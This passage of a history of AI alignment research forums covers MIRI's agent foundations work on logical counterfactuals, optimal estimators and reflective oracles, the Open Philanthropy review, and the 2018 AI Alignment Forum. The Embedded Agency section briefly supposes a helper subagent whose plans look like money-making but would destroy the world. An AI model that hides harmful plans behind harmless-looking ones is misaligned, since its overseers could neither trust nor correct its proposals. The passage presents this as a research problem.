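PA cannot prove the opposite, that action 1 yields something other than 0, because it cannot prove its own consistency. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received nothing. It also implies that if the agent had taken action 1, arithmetic would have been inconsistent, as though the agent's choice could affect whether arithmetic is consistent.

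Eisenstat had a good reply to the possible objection that intuitions about such strange cases are worthless. Eisenstat pointed out that the proof runs backwards, from the action to the conclusion that the agent's search must have succeeded, although the search causes the action. To work out an action's effects in an ordinary causal model, people cut the links between the action and its causes and follow only its consequences. Nobody knew how to make the same cut in a logical proof.

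LaVictoire tried to rescue the idea after talking to Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later workshop. His post, *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, gives each statement φ a score based on d(φ), the length of its shortest proof from a chosen set of axioms:

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(φ) + d(¬φ)).

If the shortest proof of φ has 100 lines and the shortest proof of its negation has 900, φ scores 0.9. The method adds the premises that make the situation counterfactual as axioms, even though they contradict each other. In Eisenstat's example, these are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. A payoff of 10 then follows from the definition of U in a few lines, while proving a payoff of 0 requires Gödel's theorem and takes much longer. The score for 10 is therefore close to 1, as it should be. LaVictoire conjectured, without much confidence, that this would work for a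 whole class of agents and worlds if the added axioms were strong enough.

Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a slightly stronger version, which added the axiom that whatever PA proves is true. Let X be a statement that has nothing to do with the agent and has no short proof or disproof, such as a claim about a very late digit of π. Action a pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action b pays 5. The agent takes a only if there is a short proof that a pays 10, and there is none, so it takes b. The false premise that the agent takes a immediately implies that it found a short proof that a pays 10. Since whatever PA proves is true, it follows that a pays 10. This argument is equally short when X is false, even though a would then have paid 0.

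One commenter thought 10 was a reasonable answer even so. They argued that an agent sometimes has to reason from its own action back to mathematical facts, because other programs may depend on the same facts. They conceded that the same kind of reasoning had broken the original conjecture, but still considered proof length the best candidate. LaVictoire marked his version as refuted. According to Bourgon, MIRI rejected the approach but kept giving it some thought. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, uses a variant of logical induction to define counterfactuals by proof length, but it replaces ordinary probabilities with something more general.

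This is a good example of how the forum helped. Both versions of the conjecture came out of workshops, but the forum let people share a half-serious guess with others who could disprove it, and it kept a public record of the reasoning. MIRI did not formally publish this work in 2015, and without the forum most of it would probably have stayed in the memories of a few workshop participants.

### Kosoy's optimal predictors

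Kosoy instead used the forum to develop a long theory, mostly alone. According to *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Kosoy had a long career in software engineering and started alignment research in about 2015.

The theory is about logical uncertainty. Its motivating example is a bet on whether a passing car's number plate, 7614829, is a prime number. A friend offers 10 to 1 that it is not. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime, but this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to a little over 20%. The bet is therefore worth taking, although it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, asked what makes such an estimate the right one for someone with limited time to calculate.

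The answer is that no other fast method does noticeably better on average. Let χ(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no, and let k set the difficulty of the questions. A fast program P is optimal if, for every other fast program Q,

E[(P(x) − χ(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − χ(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of difficulty k and ε(k) shrinks towards zero very quickly. "Fast" means running in polynomial time. Kosoy first called these programs optimal predictors and later optimal estimators.

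P's estimates behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions, the answer is yes for about 70% of the questions to which P assigns 70%. The estimates for two mutually exclusive possibilities add up, and the usual rule for conditional probability holds. Kosoy also proved that, under a looser definition of ε, an optimal estimator exists for every problem of this kind if the program can receive a short hint for each level of difficulty. If a program can quickly generate sample questions with roughly correct answers, the estimator can instead test every short program on the samples and use the one with the smallest error.

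This is a narrower aim than Garrabrant's. Anyone can check whether 7614829 is prime in a known amount of time and settle a bet on it, but a bet on whether an odd perfect number exists might never be settled. Kosoy doubted that a probability for such a statement means anything, whereas logical induction assigns one to every sentence. Kosoy's restriction makes the theory easier to connect with mainstream complexity theory, but it leaves out many statements mathematicians most want to guess about.

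For most of 2015 and 2016 this work existed only as forum posts and an unpublished draft. Kosoy released the full manuscript in August 2016, and MIRI described it as one of its two main results on logical uncertainty that year, the other being logical induction.

### Reflective oracles

In the first welcome post, Fallenstein promised to write about ideal agents that can reason about a world containing other agents just like them. That topic became the work on reflective oracles, which moved from the forum into published papers more smoothly than any other work described here.

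The difficulty shows up in Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs that can read each other's code, each might try to run the other to see what it will do, but then neither ever finishes. Perfect prediction is impossible anyway, because the loser would have switched. Game theorists avoid this by letting players randomise, but they treat the players as special objects, separate from the rest of the world.

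*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a device O that answers questions about programs, including programs that themselves consult O. When asked whether a program returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random. Suppose a program asks O whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if O answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, so O is allowed to answer at random. The paper proves that an oracle exists that can answer all such questions under these rules at once.

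An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions with expected payoffs u₀ and u₁, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2,

and asks whether this is greater than one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. Agents that do this end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies each plays heads half the time. The agents need no list of who the players are, because to each of them the others are just part of the environment.

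No ordinary computer can be a reflective oracle, so this is a theory of ideal agents rather than a design for real ones. Jan Leike, who had spoken about decision theory at the Canberra meetup, worked with Taylor and Fallenstein to apply it to the grain of truth problem. The problem is to find a large class of strategies such that players who learn about each other can give some probability to what their opponents actually do, even though each opponent is also learning. Their solution appeared in 2016 at UAI, a leading conference on reasoning under uncertainty. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends it to players who do not know which game they are in. Researchers were still building on the idea a decade later, which is good evidence that the forum could start lasting work.

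### The argument over scope

The forum's rules caused an argument on the day it opened. They listed recent advances in AI and machine learning as off-topic, along with anything nobody could yet usefully formalise. One LessWrong reader worried that this would encourage people to add mathematics for show. LaVictoire changed the wording, and the welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!*, instead excludes "general advances" in machine learning and "non-technical philosophizing", unless they bear directly on a relevant topic.

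This did not satisfy the sharpest critic, who called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower". The critic objected mostly to MIRI's habit of studying agents with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world. The critic argued that real AI systems would combine many special techniques and look nothing like AIXI, so proofs about AIXI might not apply to them. The critic also thought that theory and practice usually advance together, and suggested the practical problem of stopping recommendation systems from showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. Solving it would help people immediately and teach researchers something about giving machines values. A purely theoretical approach, the critic said, would be useless until nearly finished, while human-level AI might be only 10 to 15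 years away.

A contributor who was studying for a master's degree in AI while working for MIRI gave the fullest reply. The contributor said that small-scale value learning, as in the advertising example, would be on topic, and so would an argument about whether deep learning systems can learn human values. But the contributor argued that designing a safe AI is easier if computing power is unlimited, and that it is hard to say much about the realistic case without making progress on the easier one. Methods that work for weak systems might also fail for a superintelligence facing decisions unlike any in its training. The contributor cited Turing, who worked out the theory of computation before general-purpose computers existed. The critic replied that Babbage had designed such a machine a century earlier.

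The historical examples settle little because there are plenty on both sides. The argument from the easier case is better: if nobody can say what a safe agent with infinite computing power would do, something is missing that faster hardware will not supply. But this shows only that the theory would be valuable, and the critic also asked whether it would arrive in time. The critic has been largely right about the timing. The contributor thought human-level AI within 10 to 15 years fairly unlikely, and MIRI later decided that its research was going too slowly.

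### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy investigated similar doubts more formally. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. These included Kosoy's draft and logical induction, which was still unpublished. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work, though only Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey assessed logical induction. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

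Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the reviewed output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Kosoy's draft received "very mixed reviews", but the reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem-proving paper thought it technically impressive.

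Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It was unsure of its own assessment, partly because few people were qualified to judge the work. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and drawing more researchers into the field.

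Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that two of the papers on logical uncertainty were not compelling on their own. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for making exact statements about programs. Soares answered the objection that real systems would rely on rules of thumb by arguing that a rule of thumb which approximates something unworkable will probably not work well either. MIRI also deliberately chose problems that fitted awkwardly into academic fields, expecting some of them to be neglected rather than hard. He gave reflective oracles as an example of what this could produce.

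Soares thought the real disagreement was about two other claims. He believed that aligning a smarter-than-human AI would be very hard without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI people built first. A reviewer could not check either claim by reading a paper on probability and logic.

The argument continued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good. Gregory Lewis wrote that MIRI should have sent its most technically impressive papers, because people already doubted its technical quality. Soares replied, in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, that Open Philanthropy had asked for the most important results of 2015, and that MIRI had originally sent the four it considered most important. Lewis also found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since two of the assessors had worked with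 MIRI before. If even they were unconvinced, he thought the more likely explanation was that the research was not very good.

Lewis's point is strong, although the review came too early to judge logical induction properly. The point also exposes a weakness in Fallenstein's original plan. The forum let MIRI skip the long explanations that outsiders needed, which sped up research for insiders but did little to persuade anyone else. Soares nevertheless came to regard the time spent on write-ups in 2016 as one of the year's main mistakes, and MIRI planned to spend less time on them in 2017.

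## The replacement by the AI Alignment Forum in 2018

By 2018 MIRI's forum covered only one of several approaches to safe AI. OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams that worked on machine learning, and researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) were studying how machines could learn human values. For several months the people who ran the forum talked to the LessWrong team about building a successor on LessWrong's software.

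Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team announced a beta version of the AI Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018. He said that parts of the old site's design made maintenance difficult and made it harder for new researchers to get started. Agent foundations was also only one approach to alignment, and the two teams wanted people with different approaches to talk to each other.

Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Arnold and Jim Babcock developed the new site with support from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, EA (effective altruism) Grants, Nick Beckstead, Matt Wage and Eric Rogstad. They launched it as the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018, after a closed test and two months of open beta, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry.

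The developers estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field and thought no existing site suited discussion among them. They wrote that they might have founded a journal or a conference two decades earlier, but they expected an online forum to review new ideas faster and more thoroughly.

### How a newcomer's comment reached the researchers

Only invited members could post or comment directly on the AI Alignment Forum. The software copied everything they wrote there to LessWrong, where anyone with an account could reply. Members could also promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the forum. The forum kept its own karma, a reputation score based on other users' votes, and displayed only that score. LessWrong showed it next to a larger score combining both sites.

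Suppose a student finds a gap in a proof that a MIRI researcher has posted. The student comments on the LessWrong copy, where everyone can immediately read the comment, vote on it and reply. A forum member who thinks the comment is good promotes it, and it appears under the original post. The student can then reply to members who respond to it, earn forum karma and vote on what others write there, but still cannot start a post. Habryka explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that if members promote the student's work often and give it enough karma, the software recommends the student to the moderators as a possible member.

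On MIRI's old forum, two members had to Like a newcomer's comment before the public could see it. The new system required only one member's approval, and the comment was public in the meantime. This fixed the worst fault of the old design, because a newcomer with a rough idea could now get an answer. Full membership was probably harder to get, however, since MIRI had asked for only a few good links, while the new forum's developers planned to add members rarely.

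MIRI had moved its research off LessWrong in 2015 because the site's other topics puzzled academics, so sending newcomers there partly reversed that decision. In 2021 a researcher raised the same worry in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The researcher had not wanted a review of work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, to appear only on LessWrong, because newcomers would think of the site as a place for discussing rationality.

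A forum administrator said a related concern about LessWrong's public image was valid, but thought the benefits of the connection outweighed it. Many of the researchers the team most wanted to attract already read LessWrong, and earlier alignment forums had usually failed because too few people took part.

### What the first users thought

Thirty-four people invited to the open beta answered a survey about how often they would want to see various kinds of post if the forum published one a day. On the scale, 1 meant once a year, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts. New theory of the kind typical of MIRI or CHAI averaged 4.4, machine-learning work typical of OpenAI or DeepMind 4.2, informal discussion of research methods 4.1, and clearer explanations of existing research 3.7. Forecasts about artificial general intelligence tied for last at 2.2. The respondents wanted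 both theory and machine learning, which supports the decision to widen the forum's scope, although the developers had chosen whom to invite.

The survey also asked whether the connection with LessWrong would make people contribute more or less. On a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant it didn't matter, the mean was 3.7 and the median was 3. Only one person answered below 3, which meant they expected to contribute less.

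The respondents' predictions added up to about one post and 3.2 comments a day. *Welcome & FAQ!*, which the forum's team published in 2021, reports that several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in nearly three years. That is roughly two posts and more than eight comments a day, compared with two or three posts a week on MIRI's forum in 2015.

Some LessWrong users complained during the beta. One disliked the omega symbols that marked forum posts and karma, because they made it obvious on every page who had the moderators' approval. This user asked the team to at least hide the difference, but liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialist topics.

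Others objected when participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme published many posts on a single day, saying that each post would get more discussion if the posts were spread out. The participants had spent that day writing up their ideas, and the organisers had not expected so many to finish, because the previous year's programme had produced about two posts. The organisers had wanted the participants to comment on each other's work, but this happened less than they had hoped.

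The complaints about mathematical text were more serious because the site was meant to replace MIRI's forum. On the old forum, authors could write an essay in any editor for LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use, and paste it in with few changes. The new editor turned every formula into a separate object. If an author copied a formula and edited the copy, the original changed too, but the change showed only after the post was saved. The person who found this bug said it had made them doubt their sanity. Authors also could not search inside formulas or edit the abbreviations they had defined. The team then added LaTeX to the site's plain-text editor, and by the launch authors could paste in mathematics again.

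The team also worked with MIRI to import all the old forum's posts and redirect each old web address to the matching page on the new site. Habryka planned to shut the old forum down within weeks of the launch. The import mattered because MIRI had never formally published some of the work, such as Sam Eisenstat's counterexamples on logical counterfactuals.

### Embedded Agency

The forum launched with three series of introductory posts, each on a different approach to alignment. Rohin Shah of CHAI wrote and compiled one on value learning. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who had founded the Los Angeles group and by then worked at MIRI, wrote *Embedded Agency*, which presents agent foundations as a single problem. They released an illustrated version and turned the series into a paper the following February.

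*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the problem with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, is like Alexei because it is not computable and so could not be part of any of the computable worlds it considers.

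Emmy, in contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. Her decision is part of the world, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. She can also alter herself, perhaps for the worse.

Garrabrant had divided MIRI's agenda into four parts in 2017, and the series follows that division. Decision theory includes logical counterfactuals, and "embedded world-models" includes logical uncertainty. "Robust delegation" covers self-trust, value learning and corrigibility, which all concern an agent that hands its goals to a more capable successor. "Subsystem alignment", which was new to MIRI's agenda, is about keeping an agent's parts from working against it. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might build a helper whose only goal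 is to make money. The helper could suggest plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world.

The series also gives a sharper version of the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar notes. An agent that knows its own code may know that it will not take the ten. If A is the event of taking the ten and B is any outcome, the usual formula for conditional probability then fails:

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0.

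An agent that relies on proofs does worse. Suppose it takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let S be the statement "taking the five yields 5, and taking the ten yields 0". The argument then goes as follows:

- Suppose that S has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five.
- The first half of S is then true, because the five does yield 5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten and a false premise implies anything.
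- So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, which means that they prove □S → S.
- By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove S itself.

The agent finds that proof and takes the five. Searching for longer doesn't help, because a long enough search guarantees the mistake.

*Embedded Agency* may have been better as a statement of MIRI's research than as a first introduction to the field. One reader who became interested in alignment in late 2021 started with it because it topped the forum's reading list. In a comment on *Welcome & FAQ!*, they called the illustrated version confusing for a beginner, though they later appreciated the series.

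### MIRI keeps its research private

Less than four weeks after the launch, Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Its researchers would keep most results inside the organisation unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. MIRI had been moving towards this policy since early 2017.

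One reason was the fear of helping people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares thought a better understanding of alignment could turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower limits for each answer and so makes computations more trustworthy but not faster. MIRI could safely publish work of that kind. But it could also be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Since Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which it would be, he favoured waiting, perhaps for a very long time.

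MIRI's researchers reported that the fear also made them hold back from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The Los Angeles group had dealt with the same worry in 2014 by ruling out certain topics. Under the new policy, researchers could explore an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

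Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He thought most of MIRI's work at the time was at best like Michael Faraday's notes on electromagnetism, which filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations. Explaining that work took time that researchers could spend making progress.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to attract and judge new researchers, get useful criticism from outside and show donors what they were paying for. He was not very worried about the loss to other researchers, although he acknowledged that those who cared about the same problems would find it harder to collaborate with MIRI on its newer research.

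The policy weakened the case for a public forum just as the new one opened. Benya Fallenstein had started the old forum so that MIRI could share results before it had time to write full papers. Soares now mentioned that he had found a solution to the original version of the self-trust problem, but he did not share it with outside researchers and said only that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

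Some of MIRI's work stayed public. *Embedded Agency* continued, and MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists new posts on decision theory and corrigibility alongside the news of the policy. MIRI kept its newer research private. That research involved writing software to test ideas and looking for an alternative to the standard way of training neural networks. The forum continued to receive some agent foundations work, but not most of the research MIRI was newly excited about.

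### The forum in 2025 and 2026

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, runs the AI Alignment Forum. An independent board with members from the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions. In December 2025 Lightcone was looking for about $2 million to get through 2026, and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155, just above that threshold.

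The forum's rules have changed little since 2021, when the researcher who was worried about LessWrong complained of a "long and opaque process" for becoming a member, having applied three times. The administrator replied that the team did not answer applications and considered them only when it next sent out invitations. Because every member can promote other people's work, the administrator compared members to curators rather than authors. Relevant, high-quality comments on LessWrong usually reached the forum within a day. The researcher answered that a newcomer still had no way to request promotion or find out why it hadn't happened.

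The team dealt with part of this complaint in August 2021, when it began letting non-members submit work directly to the forum. Each submission appears on LessWrong immediately, and the team decides within three days whether to accept it. Anyone it turns down gets an explanation of at least one sentence. The forum's information page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, still gave these rules in November 2026. It also put membership at 50 to 100 people and warned that working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member.

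It is hard to say how much of the forum is now agent foundations, because there seems to be no count of its posts by subject for 2025 or 2026. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) analysed the alignment literature and found several subfields emerging in parallel. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, a summary of the study, reports that most work in the subfield it labels "alignment foundations" appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, and that some researchers wrote far more of it than others. The label is probably broader than MIRI's agenda, since it includes most of the field's seminal work.

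The study also found that this foundational work was largely disconnected from more applied alignment research. In 2018 the two teams had wanted to bring different approaches together, but sharing a website was evidently not enough.

The forum made the field easier to learn. Lightcone estimates that in 2017, someone relying on public material would have needed more than 200 hours to understand alignment research, if they could do it at all. By 2020, it estimates, 20 to 30 hours of good reading was enough for many people. Lightcone is judging its own work, but it also quotes Shah, who wrote in 2020 that the forum had raised the quality of the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. Shah had written some of those materials but still rated them low. Researchers still treat the forum as a main record of the field, and the reviewers went through all of its posts for *Shallow review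 of technical AI safety, 2025*.

The developers' hope that a forum could do the job of a journal has held up less well. *An Alignment Journal* argues that online forums are fast but generally cannot certify the quality of what they publish. It sets out plans for a peer-reviewed journal, with Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay as managing editors and Marcus Hutter among the advisers. The editors intend to pay reviewers and to print a reviewer's guide with each paper, explaining what it contributes and whom it is for. The journal will focus at first on foundational research, including the theory of agents, because existing conferences serve it poorly.
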